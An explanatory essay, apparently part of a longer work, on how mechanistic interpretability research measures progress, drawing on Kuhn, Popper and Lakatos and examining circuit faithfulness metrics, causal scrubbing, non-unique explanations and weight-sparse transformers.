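# How interpretability research judges its progress, and whether it can tell when a framework is failing

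## What the research is trying to do, and how a framework can fail

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which researchers explain a neural network's behaviour by identifying its internal parts and how they work together.

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights by running a training procedure that adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs are good enough, rather than by choosing them directly. Training therefore produces a working system without a description of how it works.

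The field's most ambitious aim is reverse engineering, which means using a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out the full algorithm it runs. Many researchers want this for safety. If developers could read an AI system's algorithm, they might discover, before anyone is harmed, that it misleads users or pursues an aim nobody intended.

It is hard to tell whether the field is getting closer to this. Researchers who explain part of a network can seldom check their explanation against a known answer, because nobody wrote the algorithm down. They therefore rely on a framework, a set of shared assumptions, methods and standards of success, which largely determines what they count as progress. If the framework is unsound, their work may still meet its standards for years.

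### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network is made of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds them up and, in many networks, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on a given input. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of these numbers in a layer.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020), an essay that set out much of the field's vocabulary, describes a car-detecting neuron in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The neuron responds when there are windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. A toy version with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose one earlier neuron has an activation of 1 when there are windows and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for wheels. The car neuron multiplies each activation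 by 2, adds the results and subtracts 3, and any negative total becomes 0. With both windows and wheels, the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. With windows or wheels alone, it is 2 − 3 = −1, which becomes 0, so the car neuron is active only when both are present.

"Wheel", "window" and "car" are features, properties of the input that the network represents internally. A feature often corresponds to a direction, a weighted combination of neurons in one layer. In the simplest case, the direction is a single neuron. The three features and the two weights that join them make up a circuit, a subset of the network that carries out one piece of behaviour. Ablation means switching off or replacing part of the network's activity to see what changes. For example, setting the wheel neuron to zero when the input shows a car makes the car neuron drop from 1 to 0.

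The ablation is good evidence that the wheel neuron matters to the car neuron, but no evidence that "wheel" is the right name for it. A neuron that responded to any dark circle would have given the same result on the same photograph.

For this reason, Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that a family of neurons in InceptionV1 were what they took them to be, curve detectors. They generated images to maximize each neuron's activation, and the images showed curves. They looked at the photographs that activated each neuron most, and tested it with artificial curves. When they rotated a curve, one neuron gradually stopped firing as the next one in the family started. They examined the incoming weights, checked which later neurons used the curve detectors, and set weights by hand to build a replacement that behaved much like the original. They did not rule out that something other than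 a curve might occasionally activate the neurons, and they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

### The working assumptions

From studies like this one, Olah and colleagues drew three claims about neural networks in general:

1. Features are the basic units of networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
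3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks, including networks with different tasks. This is the universality claim.

The essay presents all three claims as speculative. It compares them with three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of his survive in modern form, but the other, about how cells form, was badly wrong. The essay cites thousands of hours of looking at individual neurons as evidence for features and circuits, but it calls the evidence for universality anecdotal. Curve detectors and a few other simple visual features had turned up in several image-recognition networks.

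The essay also treats universality as less essential than the claims about features and circuits. Losing universality "wouldn't be completely fatal", since researchers could still study a handful of important models one at a time, but they would have no such fallback if either of the other claims failed. The essay also presents all three claims partly as advice on how to look at a network. This makes them harder to test, because advice can be useful even when the claim behind it is false, and people can keep following it long after the evidence has gone against that claim.

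Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several things that seem unrelated, were a known difficulty from the start. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can interpret it. Olah and colleagues suggested that a network spreads features over shared neurons so that it can represent more features than it has neurons, which they called superposition. The layer after InceptionV1's car-detecting neuron seemed to do this, mixing the car feature into neurons that mostly detected dogs. Researchers still dispute how good the evidence for superposition is.

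### Four things that can fail

People sometimes say that interpretability is working, or that it has failed, without specifying whether they mean a method, an assumption about networks, the programme of full reverse engineering, or the goal of making AI safer. Evidence against one of these is not necessarily evidence against the others.

A method can fail without undermining the framework's assumption that networks contain features and circuits. Suppose a researcher ablates the wheel neuron in a real network and the car neuron stays active. The wheel neuron may still be part of the circuit, because the network may contain a second wheel neuron that makes up for the loss. In that case, a researcher who relied on the ablation would wrongly conclude that the first wheel neuron plays no part, even though the circuit is an ordinary one.

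The programme can survive a false assumption. If every network formed its own features, for example, researchers would have to start afresh with each new model. Reverse engineering would take far more work, but they could still attempt it on a model that mattered enough. Even if every assumption holds, the programme can fail because of the size of the networks. Researchers can work out a circuit of three neurons in an afternoon, but a network with billions of weights may contain more circuits than people can ever get through, and the small connections they set aside may together account for much of what the network does.

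Interpretability research could improve safety without fully reverse engineering a network. A tool that caught one kind of deception in time would be useful even if researchers didn't understand the rest of the network. A method that finds circuits well also may not make anyone safer. Researchers might recover a complete algorithm but find that it is too long for anyone to check, or that the company released the model two years earlier.

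The separation is not absolute, and a defender of the framework can rely on it too heavily. Repeated failures can be strong evidence against an assumption even when each one has a plausible ordinary explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new method built on an assumption has a 60% chance of failing if the assumption is true and a 95% chance if it is false. Someone who starts at even odds should be only about 61% confident that the assumption is false after one failure. After five independent failures, the odds that it is false are about ten to one. Failures of five variants of a single method would be much weaker evidence, because they are not independent.

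### Choosing problems that have solutions

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) discusses how a framework affects which problems scientists choose. Kuhn, a historian of science, used "paradigm" for the shared achievements that guide a scientific community, and "normal science" for work that takes a paradigm for granted. He compared normal science to solving puzzles. A jigsaw tests skill because everyone knows that a solution exists. Pieces picked at random from two different boxes are not a puzzle, because they may not fit together. Finding a cure for cancer or a lasting peace may not be a puzzle either, however much it matters, because it may have no solution.

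A paradigm gives scientists a criterion for choosing problems, which is that a problem should have a solution if the paradigm is right. These are largely the only problems the community encourages its members to work on. Kuhn thought normal science seems to move so fast partly because its practitioners work on problems that "only their own lack of ingenuity should keep them from solving."

Success on these problems is weak evidence for the paradigm, because researchers chose them expecting to succeed. Failure is also weak evidence against it. Kuhn observed that when a project in normal science misses the expected result, colleagues usually attribute the failure to the scientist rather than to nature. Other problems are never taken up because nobody can state them in the paradigm's terms, and Kuhn noted that these can include socially important ones. Whether an AI system is hiding an aim might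 well be one of them.

Kuhn was describing how science works, not complaining about it. For much of the eighteenth century, no one could derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and some scientists proposed changing the law of gravitation at short distances. Most kept Newton's laws, and in 1750 one of these scientists found out how to apply them successfully. Scientists would never have solved the problem if they had dropped their framework at every obstacle.

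The harm comes when outsiders take the solved puzzles for a fair sample. Suppose a group tries a new method on 100 behaviours of a network, explains 25 of them, and publishes only those 25. A reader of the papers sees 25 attempts and 25 successes, though the method works a quarter of the time. If another method explained 80 behaviours but the group stopped writing after the same 25, the papers would show the same record, and readers could not use them to tell the two methods apart.

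This can happen without anyone hiding anything. Experienced researchers may sense which 75 behaviours look hopeless and never try them, so there are no failures to publish. One remedy is to have someone else choose the behaviours, or to choose them at random. If an outsider drew five of the 100 behaviours at random, the method that works on 25 of them would explain all five only about once in 1,400 such draws.

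Olah and colleagues saw part of the difficulty. They granted that one would expect a network to detect curves, so understanding a curve detector proves little. They therefore added an example that nobody had guessed in advance, neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, apparently to detect the edges of objects against a blurred background. This example is better because it shows that the methods can find something unexpected. But they still selected it after they had understood it, and it doesn't show how many neurons they would have failed to explain.

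Strictly, Kuhn's account applies to fields that have a paradigm, and in 2020 the same essay argued that interpretability had none. Researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use, or how to evaluate the results. Some have since argued that the field has a paradigm and that it is in crisis. Still, a small group can choose its problems in this way long before a whole field does.

### Predictions that could fail

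The field had no agreed standard for judging claims about circuits, so Olah and colleagues proposed borrowing one from the natural sciences. They argued that such claims should be falsifiable, an idea from the philosopher Karl Popper. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do.

In *Science*, a lecture on what separates science from its imitations, Popper (1957) traced the idea to Vienna in 1919, when he was working with the psychologist Alfred Adler. He described to Adler a child's case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, and Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his thousandfold experience, and Popper replied that with this new case it was presumably thousand-and-one-fold. It troubled Popper that the theory could explain any behaviour,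 so that a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one would both have counted in its favour.

By contrast, Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear slightly displaced. Astronomers could check this during an eclipse, and before Einstein everyone would have expected otherwise. If the stars had not shifted, the theory would have been refuted. Popper concluded that confirmations are easy to find for nearly any theory and should count only when they come from a risky prediction. A theory's supporters can always save it by adding an assumption after a failed prediction, but doing so means "destroying, or at least lowering, its scientific status".

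The distinction matters in practice for interpretability. Suppose a researcher collects the twenty photographs that most activate a neuron, sees wheels in most of them and labels it a wheel neuron. People can usually find a common theme in almost any twenty pictures, so this exercise could hardly have failed. If the researcher instead predicts that the neuron will not activate on dinner plates, and that deleting a certain weight will stop the network from recognising buses, either prediction could turn out false.

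### When to give up

Popper's rule is too strict if it means dropping a theory at the first failed prediction. Imre Lakatos pointed out that good scientists do not do this. In his essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), he argued for judging a whole research programme, a series of theories that share a hard core. The programme's members have decided not to give up the hard core. When a prediction fails, they adjust or replace the auxiliary hypotheses around it, which form a protective belt.

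Logic allows this, as Alan Musgrave and Charles Pigden explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016). If the hard core and the auxiliary hypotheses together imply an observation that does not occur, at least one of these premises is false, but the argument does not show which. For example, Newton's laws predict a planet's position only when combined with assumptions about the masses and positions of other bodies. If the planet strays from its predicted path, an astronomer can keep the laws and look for an unknown body pulling on it.

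That freedom could protect any theory indefinitely, so Lakatos needed a way to tell good programmes from bad ones. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something new and such predictions come true at least occasionally. Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet decades ahead. A programme is degenerating if its new predictions fail, or if its members only fit explanations to facts that others have already found. Lakatos also described a form of decline that is easy to mistake for progress. Each solution creates a new problem, until researchers work only on problems they created themselves and no longer address their original question.

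In mechanistic interpretability, the claims about features and circuits look like the hard core, and universality looks like part of the protective belt, since its own proponents could give it up. Superposition also belongs in the belt. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars contradicts the simplest picture, in which each neuron stands for one feature. Superposition explains why that picture fails while keeping the claim about features. Popper might have called this a rescue, but Lakatos would have asked what else superposition predicts. *Zoom In* suggested that the network can share neurons between cars and dogs because the two seldom appear together. If so, features that often appear together should share neurons less, which researchers can check.

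Lakatos never said how long scientists may stay with a degenerating programme. In a radio lecture, Lakatos (1973) said that a programme may need decades to get off the ground, and that it is not dishonest to stay with a degenerating one and try to revive it, so long as its record stays public. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend had already objected to this leniency in the volume that Lakatos and Musgrave edited. He argued that such a standard has practical force only with a time limit, since what looks like decline may be the start of a long advance. But any limit is arbitrary: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Lakatos answered that philosophers appraise programmes and do not advise scientists or funders on what to do with them. Feyerabend thought that a standard that forbids nothing is hardly a standard. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy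 entry still counts the dilemma as an open problem.

History gives some reason to be patient with a framework. Copernicus's theory that the earth circles the sun, published in 1543, implied that the nearer stars should shift slightly against the farther ones over the year, but nobody detected the shift until 1838. Quick verdicts have also been wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment was a degenerating programme. In 1987 James Flynn documented large rises in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme became more successful than its rival.

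Astronomers could wait three centuries, but people who want interpretability for the safety of AI cannot, because companies release new systems whether or not anyone understands them. Their goal therefore comes with a time limit even where the philosophy does not, and a programme may be good science but too slow for safety. Researchers can also set their own limit by stating beforehand which result, by which date, would make them stop. Lakatos's one condition, a public record, is more demanding than it seems, because it would require the group in the example of the 100 behaviours to publish its 75 failures.

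For any episode in the field's history, then, there are four questions to ask:

1. **What counted as success?** A standard that any outcome would have met is no evidence of progress, and a good score on a method may have little to do with safety.
2. **Who chose the problem?** Researchers who pick their own problems can pick soluble ones without noticing that they do so.
3. **What bad news arrived, and from whom?** It makes a difference whether a group went looking for its own failures or heard about them from a rival.
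4. **What did researchers give up as a result?** They may have dropped a method, an assumption, the programme or the goal, or they may have added one more hypothesis to the belt and carried on.

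## Recovered circuits as a measure of progress

In the early 2020s, researchers who wanted to show that they understood part of a language model usually picked a behaviour, searched the network for the circuit behind it, and reported how much of the behaviour the circuit could produce on its own. They took a high percentage as a sign that the explanation was nearly right.

### The indirect-object circuit

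The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it finishes sentences that name two people, one of them twice, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next token is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time.

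They chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful and because people can follow an algorithm that solves it:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that is left.

In Kuhn's terms this was a good puzzle, since they had reason to expect a solution before they looked inside the network.

The circuit Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small consists of some of the model's 144 attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. They worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced what one head sent to the output with what it had sent on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply, the head mattered. They then looked for the heads that influenced that head, and so on towards the input.

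Three groups of heads carry out the algorithm. Duplicate Token Heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name has appeared before. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) move this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name instead and copy it to the output. Previous Token Heads and induction heads provide a second way to detect the repetition. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, it promotes "B". Unexpectedly, the induction heads in this circuit help mark where the first "John" was.

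The other two groups are not part of the algorithm. Negative Name Mover Heads make the correct answer less likely, perhaps because hedging reduces the model's loss when it is wrong. Wang and colleagues found the Backup Name Mover Heads when they checked whether they had missed anything. They switched off all the Name Mover Heads at once, and to their surprise the score fell by only 5% because other heads took over, an example of the redundancy that can make an ablation misleading. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

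The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Wang and colleagues gave its size as 1.1% of the model, counting each head separately at each position in the sentence. If each head is counted only once, the figure is 18%.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

They scored the circuit using logits, the raw numbers from which a model computes its probabilities. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is positive when the model gives the right name the higher probability. F is the average of this difference over all the sentences, and for the whole model M, F(M) = 3.56. On a single sentence, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

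To run the circuit C alone, they ablated every head outside it, replacing its activation with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. The average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes the information about which name it is. Faithfulness is the gap between the two scores:

|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46

The circuit's own score is therefore 3.56 − 0.46 = 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56. Researchers usually quote this percentage for the circuit. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so the missing 13% corresponds to a larger drop in the odds, from about 35 to 1 for the full model to about 22 to 1 for the circuit.

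Wang and colleagues did not think faithfulness was enough. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits that each do the whole job. Either would be perfectly faithful, but a researcher who found only one would have half the explanation. They therefore also asked for completeness. If one removes any set of heads K from the circuit, and the same set from the whole model, the two should still behave alike. In symbols, the incompleteness score

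|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small for every K, where C∖K is the circuit without K. In the example, let K be the whole of the circuit that the researcher found. Nothing is left of it, but the model carries on with the other circuit, so the score is large.

Minimality guards against padding. Without it, the entire network would count as a faithful and complete explanation of itself. For each head v in the circuit, there should be some set K such that, once K is gone, removing v as well makes a clear difference:

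|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large.

Each of the 26 heads changed the score by at least 1% of its original value, which is not a demanding standard. The circuit did worse on completeness. There are far too many sets K to test them all, so "Interpretability in the Wild" tested ten random sets, each whole group of heads, and ten sets from a search that added heads one by one to make the incompleteness as large as possible. Incompleteness was small for the random sets and whole groups, but it reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's F, for the sets found by the search. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody could say what they had in common.

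Their comparison with a simpler circuit is a more serious problem for faithfulness as a measure. The simpler circuit left out the backup and negative heads, so it was a poorer account of the model, but its gap was only 0.1, equivalent to a faithfulness of about 97%. Anyone choosing between the two on faithfulness alone would have picked the worse explanation. Tests with random sets K did show that the simpler circuit was less complete, though the search found about equally bad cases for both.

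The explanation also led to a prediction that could have failed. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, and the model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the increase. This is better evidence than the percentage, although they acknowledged that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit. They also did not explain the layers of ordinary neurons that alternate with the heads. The model could not do the task when all of these layers except the first were ablated.

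### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness tests which heads matter, but it doesn't test their labels. If someone swapped the names of the Duplicate Token Heads and the S-Inhibition Heads, the circuit would still score 87%. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety nonprofit where the indirect-object team worked, introduced a method that tests the labels too. It works like this:

1. The researcher draws one diagram of the network's computation and another of the simpler algorithm that the network is meant to be running, and matches each part of the algorithm to a part of the network.
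2. A program picks an input at random and works backwards from the network's output.
3. Where the researcher has matched a part of the network to a feature, the program replaces its activation with the one it has on another random input with the same value of that feature.
4. Where the researcher has left a part out as unimportant, the program uses its activation on any random input.
5. The program does the same for the parts that feed those parts, all the way back to the input, and measures how well the network still performs.

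Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher proposes that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and the network ignores the third. To test this, the researcher can run the network on (5, 6, 7) but replace A's activation with the one it has on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. If A actually records how large the number is, and later parts use this, the swap will make the network perform worse.

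The score compares losses, where the loss is a measure of error:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model) × 100%

L_model is the network's normal loss and L_scrubbed is its loss after all the swaps. L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs, so that the answers are unrelated to the network's outputs.

Redwood Research first tested its own explanation of a small network that checks whether brackets balance. Two combinations of the explanation's claims recovered 88% and 84% of the loss, and all the claims together recovered 72%. The team concluded that the explanation was subtly wrong in several ways. Even 72% overstates how well the scrubbed network performed. Its loss was 1.22, but about 26% of the sequences were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% probability would have had a loss of 0.573. The percentage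 is high because the original network is very confident, so shuffling its answers produces a very high loss, which makes the baseline very easy to beat. Much of the scrubbed network's loss may come from overconfidence, so its outputs may still carry useful information.

The second test concerned induction heads, which many researchers thought they understood. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the companion post, reports that a hypothesis similar to the published account recovered only 35% of the loss in a two-layer model. The team then revised the hypothesis to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, let information arrive by additional routes, and treat three earlier heads as special cases. The revised hypothesis recovered 86% of the loss, or 89% in the companion post.

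Some of this improvement may come from making the hypothesis less specific. A less specific hypothesis allows fewer swaps, so it passes more easily. A researcher who claimed only that every detail of the network matters would allow no swaps and recover 100%. The percentage therefore means little without knowing how much the hypothesis ruled out, which was Popper's point about confirmations. The method also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and a hypothesis can score too well by leaving out parts that work against the right answer, like the Negative Name Mover Heads.

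Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both projects, later commented on the post that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability a few months later. He said the team had also applied this stricter test to its own indirect-object circuit and got mediocre results. Few others adopted the method. Shlegeris blamed this partly on the work of implementing it and partly on incentives, because "it makes your explanations look bad". Another researcher replied that people had used it with decent success on very small networks, and that published explanations of networks doing modular arithmetic held up quite well. Shlegeris did not dispute this, but doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that was not a toy.

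### A score that depends on how one measures it

Most of the field kept using faithfulness. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit's faithfulness. For example, they can ablate whole heads or only the connections between them, and they can replace an activation with zero, with an average, or with its value on another input. No two of the seven earlier studies compared in the paper had made all the same choices.

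Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect-object circuit, which Wang and colleagues had described as a set of connections but had tested by ablating heads. Scores were substantially higher when they ablated connections instead. In the version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablated connections at specific positions in the sentence, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit's output typically favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Scores were lower when they used activations from another sentence instead of an average, and also when they ablated at every position.

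The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the percentages were calculated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Neither average describes the circuit well on either sentence. The real circuit's scores also varied widely between sentences. The middle half were spread over as much as 50 percentage points, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can match the model on average because its errors in opposite directions cancel out.

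Later circuits show that a faithfulness score means little without its context. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits for ambiguous sentences with faithfulness scores from 0.07 to 3.48, where 1 is a perfect match with the full model.

Miller and colleagues looked at a tiny network that researchers had compiled from a known program, so its algorithm was not in doubt. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing the activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, which makes the connection seem unnecessary, but setting it to zero destroys the information, which makes the connection seem essential. Both results are correct because the two ablations test different things, and Miller and colleagues did not conclude that there are no circuits.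 In the indirect-object task, setting activations to zero would test for everything the model needs, including whatever makes it predict a name next, while replacing them with template averages tests only how it picks the name.

This seems right, and it casts more doubt on the percentage than on the circuit. The 87% applies to one question, but people compared it with figures from papers on other questions as if they all measured the same thing.

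### Strict tests and rival explanations

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tried statistical tests with a fixed standard for passing. They tested six circuits from the literature. Researchers had built two of them into small networks deliberately and had discovered the other four in trained ones. The three strictest tests were these:

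- **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence.** After removal of the circuit, how well the rest of the network does on an input should be unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing connections that the testers have added at random.

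The two built-in circuits passed all three tests, which is some evidence that the tests are fair. Of the two circuits from toy models, the one for induction passed independence and minimality, and the one that completes the documentation of Python functions passed minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 small passed none of the tests. One was the indirect-object circuit, and about 20% of its connections could be removed without loss of faithfulness. The other makes the model choose a later year than the one in the prompt, and about half of its connections could be removed without loss of faithfulness.

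The failures count for more than the passes, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a flawed circuit would pass the equivalence and independence tests. Still, a circuit that recovers 87% of a score would be expected to fail a test of equivalence. Their less strict tests gave the circuits some support. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so the original researchers had found something. But in one of these tests, under a common form of ablation, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, so the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to show that the circuit is good.

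A perfect score also might not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this in a network small enough for them to try every circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network might do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

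They found 85 different circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. For each one they then listed every consistent way to read its neurons as logical operations such as AND and OR. This gave 45,543 readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each could be running. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 ways altogether, and each fit survived every intervention they used to test it. Most of these explanations contradict one another, and the standard criteria give no reason to prefer any of them.

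One objection is that the network is a toy. XOR has only four distinct cases, so the network's behaviour can rule out few explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, up to four functions. A language model does many more things, which may reduce the number further. But when the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. The burden of proof now seems to be on anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale, particularly since circuits have been extracted even from networks with random weights.

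Méloux and colleagues acknowledged that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. That is enough for some purposes, but it may not be for safety, because two explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on the untested ones, which are the inputs people worry about.

### Who picked the tasks

All these tests evaluate explanations that researchers already have, so they don't show how often researchers get one. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a 2023 series of posts, Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, complained that the field concentrated on toy models and toy tasks, presented hand-picked examples, and had produced little that an engineer could use. Casper wanted researchers to test their methods on practical jobs, such as finding a flaw that someone else had planted in a network, and also set two puzzles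 with small networks. Other researchers solved the puzzles and confirmed their answers with tests in the style of causal scrubbing, so the methods worked on at least some problems that their users had not picked.

Wang and colleagues had already given a reasonable defence of narrow tasks. Biologists learn a lot from a few model organisms, and a close study of one behaviour can turn up things that occur elsewhere. The backup heads are a good example, since their discovery gave every later researcher a reason to be careful with ablation. This justifies studying the indirect-object task once or twice, but it is a weaker reason for returning to it for years.

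Researchers have kept returning to this task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because it "has the right shape" for the study. The model gets some prompts right and some wrong, the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is earlier work to compare with. These are sensible reasons for a single study, but when many studies choose tasks for the same reasons, the literature comes to consist of studies of behaviours with one-word answers.

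A famous task also becomes a poor test, because an AI system that names the right heads when asked to investigate GPT-2 small may be remembering them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5, an OpenAI model, describes the indirect-object circuit and lists the heads reported in the literature, but credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

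Most of this work does not report how many attempts the researchers made. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025 by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, is an exception. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, arrived at particular answers, such as the second line of a rhyming couplet. To do this, they used a substitute for the model, built from parts that are easier to interpret. They reported that the method gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in the successful cases they had captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

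This figure is far more useful than another success story, because a reader can use it to discount the published examples. It is still informal, since the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying, and the rate on an outsider's prompts could well be lower. It also can't be compared with the 87% for the indirect-object circuit, which measures how well one explanation fits, not how many other behaviours would have yielded one.

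### Benchmarks and broader standards

Some researchers have responded by improving the scores. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, tests methods for finding circuits on several models and tasks, including the indirect-object task. It scores each method across circuits of many sizes, so researchers can't report only the size that scores best. It also has separate measures for two aims that a single percentage mixes up. The first measures how well a circuit does the task, so a circuit scores higher if it outperforms the full model. The second measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the model's, so 120% is as bad as 80%. This solves the problem of scores above 100%, but a method can still do well on both measures without anyone understanding the circuits it finds.

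*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, proposes a common framework for assessing claims on five dimensions, but still lists evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems. Its main question is "Does understanding how models work actually make them safer?", which no faithfulness score could answer.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They think mechanistic work does better on falsifiability than older methods, such as pictures of where a model is attending, which often only help people build intuitions. But they think many of its causal claims fall short, because several different features can seem to control the same behaviour. They give the example of a translation model whose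 training data contains only male doctors. A neuron that activates for these doctors might represent "doctor" or "male", and no example from that data can show which. The neuron is evidence of bias only if it represents "doctor", because the model would then be choosing a gender by profession. To decide between the two, a researcher has to predict what the neuron will do on sentences unlike the ones that suggested the label.

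### Networks trained to be interpretable

In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took another approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* and changed the networks. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while it still performed well.

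Gao and colleagues used a stricter ablation than Wang and colleagues had in the indirect-object work. Wang and colleagues averaged each activation over sentences from the same template, so the circuit was given the sentence's grammar and didn't have to compute it. Gao and colleagues averaged over general training text, which doesn't supply that information. They also ablated individual neurons and channels rather than whole heads. The circuits were still small. In the quotation-mark circuit, a couple of neurons detect that a quotation has opened and which kind of mark it used, and one attention head copies this to the end of the text. Among models that predicted text equally well, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones.

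This is good evidence that a network can do simple language tasks with circuits that people can follow in full. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary networks, where the same procedure found much larger circuits. Those larger circuits could be evidence that ordinary networks lack simple ones. But the comparison can't rule out that ordinary networks contain equally simple circuits whose parts are spread over many neurons, as the superposition hypothesis suggests, and that a neuron-by-neuron search can't find them.

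The researchers had again chosen the tasks, and this time they had also shaped the networks to suit the method. That is fine if developers are willing to use such networks, but the team estimated that sparse models currently need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability. The team had also not managed to keep them interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights. The researchers, including Gao, who still argues for pursuing full reverse engineering, also tried training a sparse model to mirror an ordinary one layer by layer, so that people could study the first to learn about the second. They described those results as preliminary.

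## Sparse autoencoders and the scores they were judged by

The sparse models that Gao's team built in 2025 avoid tangled neurons by changing the network. For about two years before that, much of the field left the network unchanged and trained a second one, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to untangle the first network's activations.

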